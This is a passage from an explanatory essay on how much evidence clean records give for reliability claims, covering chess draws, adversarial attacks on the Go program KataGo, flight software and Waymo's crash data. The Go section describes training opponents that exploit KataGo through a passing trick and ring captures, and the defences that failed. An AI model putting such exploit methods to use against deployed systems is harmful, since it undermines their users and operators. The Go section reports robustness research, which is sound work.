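The draws support "chess is a draw" only to the extent that these players would have found a forced win if there were one. Suppose that White does have a forced win, and has a 5% chance of finding it and playing it through in each game. If the games are independent, the probability of 126 draws is 0.95^126, or about 1 in 640. If chess is a draw and the players almost never blunder, the probability of 126 draws is close to 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a draw is more than 600. But if White's chance of finding the win is 0.1% in each game, the probability of 126 draws is about 88%, and the likelihood ratio is only 1.13. The strength of the evidence therefore depends almost entirely on White's chance of finding a forced win, which we cannot learn from the results.

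We know that strong engines miss wins. In the 65th game of the Season 14 superfinal, the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero reached a position that an endgame tablebase lists as a win. Stockfish, which was losing, had found the winning line for its opponent, but Leela had not. Leela moved its pieces about until the fifty-move rule made the game a draw, one of the 81 in the match.

In other cases the organisers stop a game as a draw when both engines evaluate it as level. In Season 14 they did this after move 30 if both estimates stayed within 0.08 of zero for five moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) attributes 44% of the endings in that match to the organisers' draw rule. These results are very probably right, but they rest on two engines' estimates, not on finished games.

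The rising draw rate does not show whether chess is a draw with perfect play either. Wins come only from mistakes if chess is a draw, and almost only from mistakes if White has a very deep forced win, so in both cases they disappear as players improve. If there is a forced win, the draw rate would fall again only when players became strong enough to find it.

The calculation with 126 independent games is also too generous, because the players share most of their tools. Edwards, in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, says players have powerful engines such as Stockfish and Leela, databases of millions of games, a Chinese database that rates opening moves, and tablebases. While the 33rd final was in progress, Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, joked that the draws were no wonder with 17 versions of Stockfish playing. Engines can also repeat whole sequences of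 moves. When two engines swapped colours for a second game in the Season 27 superfinal, they played the same 21 moves after the fixed opening as in the first game, counting each side's moves separately.

In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) rejects as a fantasy the idea that correspondence players simply copy an engine. He credits the draws to players who have learned to work with engines and put in enormous amounts of time. For example, the computer recognised one of his piece sacrifices as good only when he made it examine the consequences. This suggests that the players add something of their own, and the 126 games are therefore better evidence than a single engine playing itself 126 times, though they are still not 126 independent attempts to find a win.

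Suppose chess has a forced win, and there is a 50% chance that none of the players' tools can find it. The probability that every game is drawn is then at least one half, whether the players finish 126 games or a million. An unbroken run of draws can therefore favor the hypothesis that chess is a draw over the hypothesis that it has a forced win by a likelihood ratio of at most 2. Past experience gives some reason to take such shared weaknesses seriously. When Edwards checked his old correspondence games with newer engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them, although he had cherished those games and won tournaments with them. In Go, programs that had beaten champions lost to an opponent trained to beat them.

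There are better reasons to believe that chess is a draw than the number of drawn games. The American grandmaster Larry Kaufman thinks that if White plays the opening well, Black can probably waste one move early on and still draw, though a second wasted move should lose. If he is right, White's extra move at the start of a normal game falls well short of what White needs to win. Such judgements come from studying how advantages grow and shrink, and they probably justify high confidence, but the people and engines making them cannot calculate every line to the end of the game.

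### What mathematicians and computers have proved

One general result covers every game of chess. Textbooks credit it to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on the theory of chess in 1913. Exactly one of three statements is true:

- White can force a win.
- Black can force a win.
- Each side can force at least a draw.

The proof works backwards from finished games, as the checkers databases do. A position's value follows from the values of the positions the player can move to, so we can work back to the starting position as long as every game must end. Pawns never move backwards and captured pieces never return, so a game can contain only a limited number of pawn moves and captures. If we treat the fifty-move limit as an automatic end to the game, every game is finite.

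This proof shows that chess has a value, but not which of the three values it is. Carrying out the procedure would mean assigning a value to about 4.8 × 10^44 possible positions.

Moving first does not by itself guarantee that White can avoid a forced loss. Claude Shannon proved in 1950 that Black has no forced win in a variant of chess where players may pass. If Black had one, White could pass on the first move, leaving Black to move first in a mirror image of the original position. White could then use Black's winning strategy. Both players would be able to force a win, which is impossible, so White can secure at least a draw in this variant. Game theorists call this a *strategy-stealing argument*.

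In ordinary chess a player must move, and in some positions, called *zugzwang*, every legal move makes that player's position worse. Such positions are common in endgames. Nobody seriously thinks the starting position is one of them, but Shannon's argument does not rule it out, so even the claim that White can avoid losing remains unproved.

Endgame tablebases give the proven value of every non-trivial position with up to seven pieces, including the two kings. The first complete set required a supercomputer and 140 terabytes of storage, and a later version fits into 18.4 terabytes. The tables for eight pieces are unfinished. In the longest known seven-piece win, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, ignoring the fifty-move rule, and engines cannot play it correctly without the tablebase.

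Tablebases have also overturned what experts believed, as in the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. In 1851 the analysts Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position with the king and knight close to a corner, and for more than a century most authorities accepted that the weaker side could avoid losing there. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a computer to work out every position in this ending and found that the bishops generally win, although the stronger side may need up to 66 moves to capture the knight.

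The experts' mistake is understandable, because human players did not know how to win the ending, and their games and analysis gave them little reason to doubt that it was a draw. A win that takes 66 moves without a capture also conflicts with the fifty-move rule, though for a time the international federation allowed extra moves in some endings of this type. Some positions are therefore wins for the bishops, but not under tournament rules. Edwards faced the same rule in a game that he drew in the 32nd final. He had a plan that he believed would break through, but he gave it up because it needed more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

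Changing the rules can also change who wins. In losing chess, which starts from the normal position, players try to get rid of all their pieces and must capture whenever they can. The mathematician Mark Watkins used a large computer search to prove that White can force a win by first moving the king's pawn one square. Compulsory captures kept the search manageable, as they did in checkers. The result is a weak solution, like the one for checkers, and it shows that moving first can be enough to win on the full board with the usual pieces. Another computer analysis found that Gardner's minichess, a version of chess on a 5 × 5 board, is a draw.

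### A proof that does not work

People regularly claim to have proved that chess is a draw. In *Chess is solved*, a draft paper posted on a computer chess forum in August 2024, Kaan (2024) offered what he called an ultra-weak solution, meaning a proof of the result of perfect play without a full strategy. He began with the quickest checkmates. White can win in three moves only if Black plays absurdly, which is easy to avoid, and the same is true of the mates in four, five and six moves that he listed. He argued that Black usually has more and more possible moves as the game goes on, so later checkmates must be even easier to avoid, and concluded that Black can avoid them all.

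This has the outline of a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds for the first case and that whenever it holds for one case, it holds for the next. Kaan's statement, that White has no forced checkmate within n moves, is true for small n. The missing step is to show that if it is true for n, it is also true for n + 1.

That step fails in the seven-piece position with the 549-move win. Someone checking that position would find no forced mate in one move, none in two, and so on up to 548, and would then find one in 549. The starting position of chess may well be different, but a proof would have to show why, which a list of avoidable short mates doesn't do.

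The growing number of moves does not prove that chess is a draw either. A lone king facing a king and queen often has several legal moves at each turn, so the number of possible games grows quickly, but the defender normally loses all of them. A draw depends on whether at least one of the available moves holds it.

Kaan tried to supply such moves with a second argument. He wrote that opening theory gives Black about three equalising moves at each turn, and so 3^40 ways to hold the balance over forty moves. He put White's chance of winning against all of them at 1 in 3^40. (He gave 3^40 as about 2.8 × 10^22, but it is about 1.2 × 10^19.) The calculation assumes what it is meant to prove. Opening theory calls a move equalising when players and engines judge that it leads to a level game, and if White had a forced win, all those judgements would be wrong. The calculation also treats the outcomes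 of different lines as independent random events, although they all follow from the same rules.

Graham Laight, another member of the forum, agreed that chess is a draw and called the evidence overwhelming. But he objected that Kaan had confused proof by induction with inductive reasoning, which generalises from examples, as when someone sees two grey elephants and concludes that all elephants are grey. Kaan then conceded that his argument had a hole, though he called it a minor one. White might have a first move that slowly builds an advantage and leads to checkmate after about 200 moves, and Kaan's method would not detect it. He cited the Chinese opening database, which consists largely of engine estimates, to rule this out, and still claimed that chess was solved.

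A proof for chess could follow the same plan as the one for checkers. Even in the best case, it would need to examine about 2 × 10^22 positions, which is the square root of the total number of chess positions and some 200 million times as many as the forward search for checkers examined. Schaeffer has said that no one could attempt this without a breakthrough such as quantum computing. He did not rule it out, because he had learned from checkers never to underestimate advances in technology.

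## Go: champion-level programs beaten by a trained opponent

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its *liberties*. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass in turn, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and nobody has solved it on the full board. Programs have played Go far better than people for years, but one of the strongest lost nearly every game to an opponent that beginners can beat.

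### The record up to 2022

KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. The search uses these suggestions to look ahead. The number of *visits* is roughly how many positions it examines before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and the strongest version in 2022 had trained on about 57 million of these games.

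There is less evidence from games against professionals. ELF OpenGo, a similar program, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top thirty players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this record shows only that the program's win rate against such players is above 83%, with 95% confidence. They estimated KataGo's strength through a chain of games between programs, starting from ELF OpenGo. With 512 search visits per move, KataGo was rated more than 600 points above the best human player, so it should win about 97 games in 100 against that player. Without any search, it played like a weak professional.

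The chain assumes that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. This is reasonable among players who all try to play good Go. KataGo had also been in public use for three years as a practice partner and analysis tool, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they later found.

### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a small new network by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, rather than against itself as in ordinary self-play. They trained it only on its own moves. It therefore learned to beat one particular player, which is easier than learning to play well. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's replies. The team could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

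The new network started out random and would have lost every game against a strong program. The team therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, and moved to a stronger version whenever the network was winning often enough. Later they also increased KataGo's search in steps.

The first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, so that the game ended while KataGo was still behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training that used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The team then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might change the result, and the patched program beat this opponent in all 1,000 games. When the team repeated the training against the patched program, the second opponent won all 1,048 games in which KataGo did not search, without using the passing trick. It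 also beat KataGo without the patch, as the table shows.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the second opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Search helps KataGo defend itself, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had gone wrong with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

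### How a beginner beats the opponent that beat KataGo

The second opponent wins by capturing a ring of stones. It places a small group that looks dead, lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring, and then slowly surrounds that ring from outside. For most of the game KataGo could save the ring with simple moves, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Wu suspects that the network works out a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone and cannot detect when the information has returned to where it started. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe.

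A person who has played for a few months can see the danger of the ring. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 90% before the tenth move. A strong human would have had the same advantage, because the opponent's early moves are poor. The opponent gives away most of the board to set up the ring and has little left if the trap fails. A novice on the team beat it, as did many visitors to an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about the level of a beginner. KataGo beats professionals, who would easily beat these amateurs, so the ranking that the strength estimate relied on does not hold for this opponent.

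People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the recorded games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With a handicap that large, a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine and other players have beaten several other leading programs in the same way, so the weakness is not limited to KataGo.

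### Three defences

Wu tried the most direct remedy first. From December 2022, he started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023, the opponent from the table lost all 400 games against a new version with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against this version, and the opponent won 47% of 400 games even when KataGo had 4,096 visits.

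*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo with this defence and tried two others. The first was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent until its results stopped improving, and then the opponent trained against the improved KataGo. The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that this could explain the trouble with large rings. The team used a *transformer* instead, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it from scratch on its own games.

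The table shows how a newly trained opponent fared against each defence.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Won by the new opponent | Opponent's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

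The opponent trained to beat the transformer needed more computing than the transformer itself, partly because the team trained the transformer only briefly. The transformer still reached about the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

All the opponents in this table used rings. Another opponent beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no reason, but won far less often when KataGo searched more. A different opponent, trained separately against the arms-race program, left many of its own stones open to capture and looked quite unlike the earlier ones. KataGo's developer, discussing *Beyond the Board*, an article on the same research, said that this attack and the one on the transformer were still attacks on rings.

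Each defence worked against the opponents it had trained on. With a little search, the program at the end of the arms race beat all the earlier opponents in the series almost every time. The defensive training took 282 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day) over the nine rounds, compared with 5,114 for training the opponents. But learning to handle one ring did not teach the network to handle rings in general. The variants are nearly the same to a human player, and someone who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all.

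The May 2024 version is the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so their results do not show how later versions would do. A clean record against the old opponents would not show this either, because the earlier defended versions also did well against the opponents they had seen. The paper also describes another group's hybrid of the two network types, which was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to some of the ring positions.

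### What 57 million games left out

With the convolutional network ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely one. Suppose a network overrates rings. Its training opponent is the same network, which also overrates rings and is unlikely to attack them, so the program almost never loses a game that would correct the error. Rings are also rare in normal play. More self-play will mostly produce more of the positions the network already prefers. In this case, as the transformer trained, it became stronger but also more vulnerable to the opponent that Wang and colleagues had trained.

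The same effect appears without a trained attacker in a well-known opening, the "Flying Dagger". Early versions of KataGo played this complicated corner sequence badly until Wu added positions from it to the training games by hand. The transformer trained without those positions, and it lost one of its games against professionals because Ryan Li played this opening. The team asked him to avoid it in the next game, which the transformer won.

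Games against ordinary human opponents add some variety to the record, but most of these opponents also try to play good moves. They would have little reason to give up most of the board to surround a ring of stones. The record up to 2022 therefore covered positions that arise when both players try to play well, and very few others.

### A thousand wins and a thousand failed attacks

If KataGo has a weakness that ordinary opponents stumble into once in 100,000 games, the probability of a run of 1,000 games without such a loss is about 99%. If it has no such weakness, the probability is 100%, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "no weakness" is about 1.01. A thousand ordinary wins therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the weakness exists.

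A thousand wins over a deliberate attacker are much stronger evidence if the attacker can change its method. The patched version of KataGo won 1,000 games against the passing opponent, then lost all 1,048 games against the next one. A fixed opponent repeats one idea, so more wins against it are not evidence about how the program handles other ideas. To learn about those, we should count searches for an attack instead of games.

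The arms race gives a rough idea of how much we can learn from one failed search for an attack. Tseng and colleagues ran eleven searches against its programs, one in each of the nine rounds and two separate ones at the end. Three of the opponents from the rounds did rather poorly against the program they had trained on. The two from the end won most games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. Five of the eleven searches therefore fell short. A strong attack existed every time, since the opponent from the ninth round beat every program in the series even when the program searched heavily.

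If a search misses an existing weakness five times in eleven, one failed search favours "no weakness" by a likelihood ratio of about 2, which is stronger evidence than a thousand ordinary wins provide. Ten independent failures would favour it by more than 2,000 to 1. But few developers would have the computing power to run many searches. Those in the arms race took about 570 GPU-days each, so a thousand would need around fourteen times the computing that went into KataGo up to May 2024.

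The failures would also not be independent, because all these searches used the same training method and most started from an opponent that an earlier search had produced. Shared tools limit what the record can show, as they do for the drawn correspondence games in chess. If there is a 5% chance that the method cannot find an existing weakness, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20, however many searches fail.

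It is also hard to tell whether a stalled search for a winning strategy would succeed with more training. The opponent that first exploited rings made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against a program using heavy search. When two searches against the arms-race program stalled, Tseng and colleagues could not say whether more training would have produced a similar jump.

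One measure of robustness is the smallest amount of computing anyone would need to train an opponent that beats the program. A successful attack sets an upper limit on this amount, but a failed attack sets no lower limit, because another method might succeed with less. A weak solution, like the one for checkers, holds no matter who searches for a winning opponent or how, because it contains a reply to every move the other side can make. Weakly solving Go on the full board would require examining about 10^86 positions even in the best case, which is the square root of the total.

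Go is closer to being solved on small boards. Wu tentatively considers 8 × 8 Go solved, though not rigorously. For 9 × 9, he publishes large collections of opening moves with KataGo's evaluations. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines rated as draws have stayed stable as the collection has grown, but some other evaluations have changed greatly since the 2024 version. The evaluations are therefore still estimates that more computing can overturn. The ring attacks won only on boards of 11 × 11 or larger, so they do not show whether these estimates are right.

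## Flight software and self-driving cars: how much failure-free use a claim needs

A Go program can lose to a strange opponent without hurting anyone, but before relying on software that controls an aircraft or a car, people want to know how often it will fail. Safety engineers often state the acceptable rate as a number. The best-known target, from civil aviation, is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would probably destroy the aircraft.

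The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that only just meets the target has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once across the fleet, and each aircraft carries many such systems. The official figure left out software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini see no good reason to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk.

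### Three billion hours without a failure

Setting the rule of three's bound, 3/n, equal to the target of one in a billion per hour gives n = 3 billion failure-free hours. A single unit would have to run for about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft that each flew 3,300 hours a year would need about 900 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways to shorten the test. Speeding it up works only for programs that receive few inputs. If a program receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so a test covering the same length of use takes more than a million years. This is one reason testing can support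 stronger claims about an emergency shutdown system, which rarely has to act.

Another idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on any given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.) The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

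A third idea comes from hardware, where engineers install several copies of a part in case one breaks. Copies of a program contain the same bugs, so three teams write separate versions and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

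Testers can't easily confirm independence either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred-year test would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of about 3 in ten billion hours, more than 300 times lower than the true rate.

### Even odds, and what other evidence adds

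Littlewood and Strigini asked how much someone with no other information could conclude from t hours without a failure. Their answer is the counterpart, for continuous running time, of Laplace's rule for a series of trials. The probability of surviving a further s hours is

t/(t + s)

As with Laplace's rule, the odds are even when s equals t, so to have even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, we would need to have already seen a billion.

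A strong prior would help, but the conclusion would then rest mostly on the prior rather than on the testing. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants even odds that a system will survive a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, practically has to believe the claim before testing begins.

They also examined other evidence that might justify such a belief. A developer's track record could help, but few developers have a long enough one. If ten earlier products all met the target, Laplace's rule still gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next will miss it, even if it closely resembles them. Littlewood and Strigini thought mathematical proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they knew of no such case. Combining clean tests, a good developer and other evidence helps, but they judged that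 it falls far short of supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

Regulators have responded in two ways. The avionics standard of the time prescribed good engineering practice instead of setting a numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. The British nuclear industry's guidelines did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed other protection as well.

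Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt was now about the simulator and the method for deciding whether each output is correct. They rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that software reliability claims have a fixed numerical limit, since a protection system with a few lines of code and a national air traffic control system obviously have different limits.

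They also argued that careful reviews and proofs give grounds for thinking that a program contains no faults, but little evidence of whether a faulty program would fail once in a million hours or once in a billion. An assessor should therefore use reviews and proofs to estimate the probability that the software has no faults, and use testing to estimate the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini regretted that nobody was counting how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

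### Ariane 5: reliable software on a different trajectory

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. The cause was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. Its software was practically the same as that flown on Ariane 4.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to software that tried to convert a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large because Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The computer running this software treated the error as a fault and shut down, as its specification required. A backup unit with identical software had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's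 main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist.

The calculation served no purpose by that time. It helped to align the sensors before launch, and on Ariane 4 it continued for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept the faulty code, presumably because it had worked well on Ariane 4 and people thought it unwise to change it.

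The number could not reach the limit on Ariane 4's flight path, so another thousand flights without a failure would have been no evidence that the code was safe on a different rocket.

Besides relying on the record, the engineers identified seven variables that could cause an error of this kind, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This reasoning was wrong for the horizontal variable, and the Board found no sign that anyone had checked it against trajectory data. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals for the new trajectory would have exposed the fault.

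### How many miles a car needs

Human drivers set a much lower standard than aviation. In 2013 about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. At 30 miles an hour, that is roughly one death per three million hours of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. The rule of three gives

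3/(1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

The claim is still possible after a death, but it requires more miles. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the required distance rises to 435 million miles. With two, the 3 becomes about 6.3 and the distance rises to 578 million miles. Estimating the actual rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20% with 95% confidence, we need about 96 deaths, or almost 9 billion miles at the human rate.

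### Waymo's record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs more than 4,000 driverless taxis in 15 American cities. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. That is very close to Kalra and Paddock's distance, but people have died in crashes involving the cars. *Data*, an Arizona news report on federal crash records, describes one such crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

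At the 2013 national rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, which is too few for a firm comparison. Clubic notes that Waymo has not driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes country roads and freeways.

Injuries are more common, so they allow a better comparison. The table gives rates per million miles from Waymo's own safety page, which covers 220.6 million miles up to March 2026.

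| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% lower |

The figures to June are almost the same. Waymo had an estimated 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The advantage varies with the type of crash. Up to March, Waymo had 13 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, compared with 340 predicted from the human rate. For front-to-rear collisions, the numbers were 73 and 139.

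### How the comparison works

Waymo estimates human drivers' crash rates from police reports and official mileage in the places where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and includes crashes regardless of who caused them. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.

Drivers never report many minor crashes to the police, while Waymo must report any contact that causes damage. The company therefore raises the human injury rate, assuming that drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.7 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 73%. Waymo does not correct the rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries in this way. It acknowledges that it cannot adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent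 late at night. It also acknowledges that its main cities get hardly any snow.

The uncertainty in a comparison of crash rates depends mainly on the number of crashes in the smaller group and the size of the difference. Waymo shows that once the human sample passes about 100 million miles, adding trillions more barely changes the result. Some critics object that 271 million miles is tiny compared with the three trillion Americans drive a year, but for crash rates this objection is weak. The small total matters more for rare events and for conditions the cars have not encountered.

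The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers judged which reported crashes were serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to call the police, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, but in Austin, Texas, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human one. The study covers 2021 to 2024, so it supports Waymo's method but doesn't confirm the figures for the later miles.

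Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports further criticism. Some critics argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old and have a distracted driver, mostly shows the value of automatic braking. The objection is fair against the claim that the software drives better than a careful person, but the comparison still estimates what happens when these taxis replace ordinary traffic. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that combined figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases and minor incidents. The institute's president, David Harkey, thinks the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

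Infobae also reports 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records, which include any physical contact. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported vehicle collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour.

Empty cars may make the comparison with human drivers look slightly better for Waymo. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one. Airbag deployments depend less on who is in the car, and they show about the same reduction.

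### A systematic fault inside a good average

In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly and illegally driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Federal regulators opened an investigation. Waymo changed the software in November, but the district reported further cases after that change. In December Waymo issued a recall, which for a fleet like this means new software on every car.

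Over much the same period, up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 79% fewer injury crashes in Austin than human drivers would have had. Such an average can hide a fault that appears only in a rare situation. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles and always drives past, and one in 10,000 of these passes injures a child. Over 271 million miles, that would injure about three children, too few to stand out in a record that already contains roughly 185 injury crashes.

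Human drivers make this mistake too, but independently of one another. All the cars in a fleet run similar software, so a fault in one is likely to be a fault in thousands, and more miles in ordinary traffic reveal little about it. Because the software is shared, one good repair can also correct every car. For both reasons, it is more useful to test the rare situation deliberately, as an attacker tested KataGo with rings, than to wait for it to occur.

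Engineers can sometimes find a fault before it causes any harm. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although, according to *Data*, federal records contained no Waymo crash in Phoenix related to freeway construction.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few people can state a full prior. An engineer may be able to justify being 90% sure that a program has no dangerous fault, but not know how to spread the remaining 10% over the possible failure rates. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and colleagues have developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for this situation. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer.

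Suppose a program has run n times without a failure, and we want the probability that it will run another n times without one. With 90% probability it cannot fail. If it can fail, call the chance of a clean run of n trials x. It then has a chance of x² of getting through both periods. The probability we want is

(0.9 + 0.1x²)/(0.9 + 0.1x)

The formula gives its lowest value, 97.4%, at x ≈ 0.49. A program with x close to 1 hardly ever fails, and one with x close to 0 would almost certainly have failed during the first n trials. So however we spread the remaining 10%, the program has at least a 97.4% chance of completing the next n trials.

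The table extends the calculation to longer and shorter periods. Its last two columns give the lowest probability consistent with the stated belief.

| Further use, relative to the clean record | No prior knowledge | 50% sure it cannot fail | 90% sure it cannot fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 91% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Equally long | 50% | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| Ten times as long | 9% | 59.6% | 92.7% |
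| A thousand times as long | 0.1% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

For a long future, the result approaches the prior. The clean record helps most in predicting the near future, because it rules out programs that fail often.

Nobody can claim that a car will never be in a fatal crash, so for cars the assessor would start from a very low rate instead of zero. Suppose instead that the only belief we can defend is "I am 90% sure that this car is at least as safe as a human driver". The most pessimistic prior then puts 90% of the probability exactly at the human rate and the other 10% just above it. A car would have almost the same record at either rate, so a clean record leaves our confidence at 90%, even after a billion miles. To learn more from the record, we need some reason, from the car's design or from tests, to think it may be much safer than a human driver.

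### Staged deployment

The table also gives a reason to introduce a system in stages. An operator starts with limited use, and if nothing goes wrong, the clean record supports a somewhat longer or larger stage. Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini worked this out for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022).

With 90% initial confidence, a stage that adds a tenth to the accumulated record has at most a 0.4% risk of a failure, and one that doubles the record has at most a 2.6% risk. The first stage has no earlier record, so its risk could be as high as 10%. Operators can make that stage less dangerous with a safety driver, low speeds or easy streets, although a record with a safety driver is weaker evidence about driving without one.

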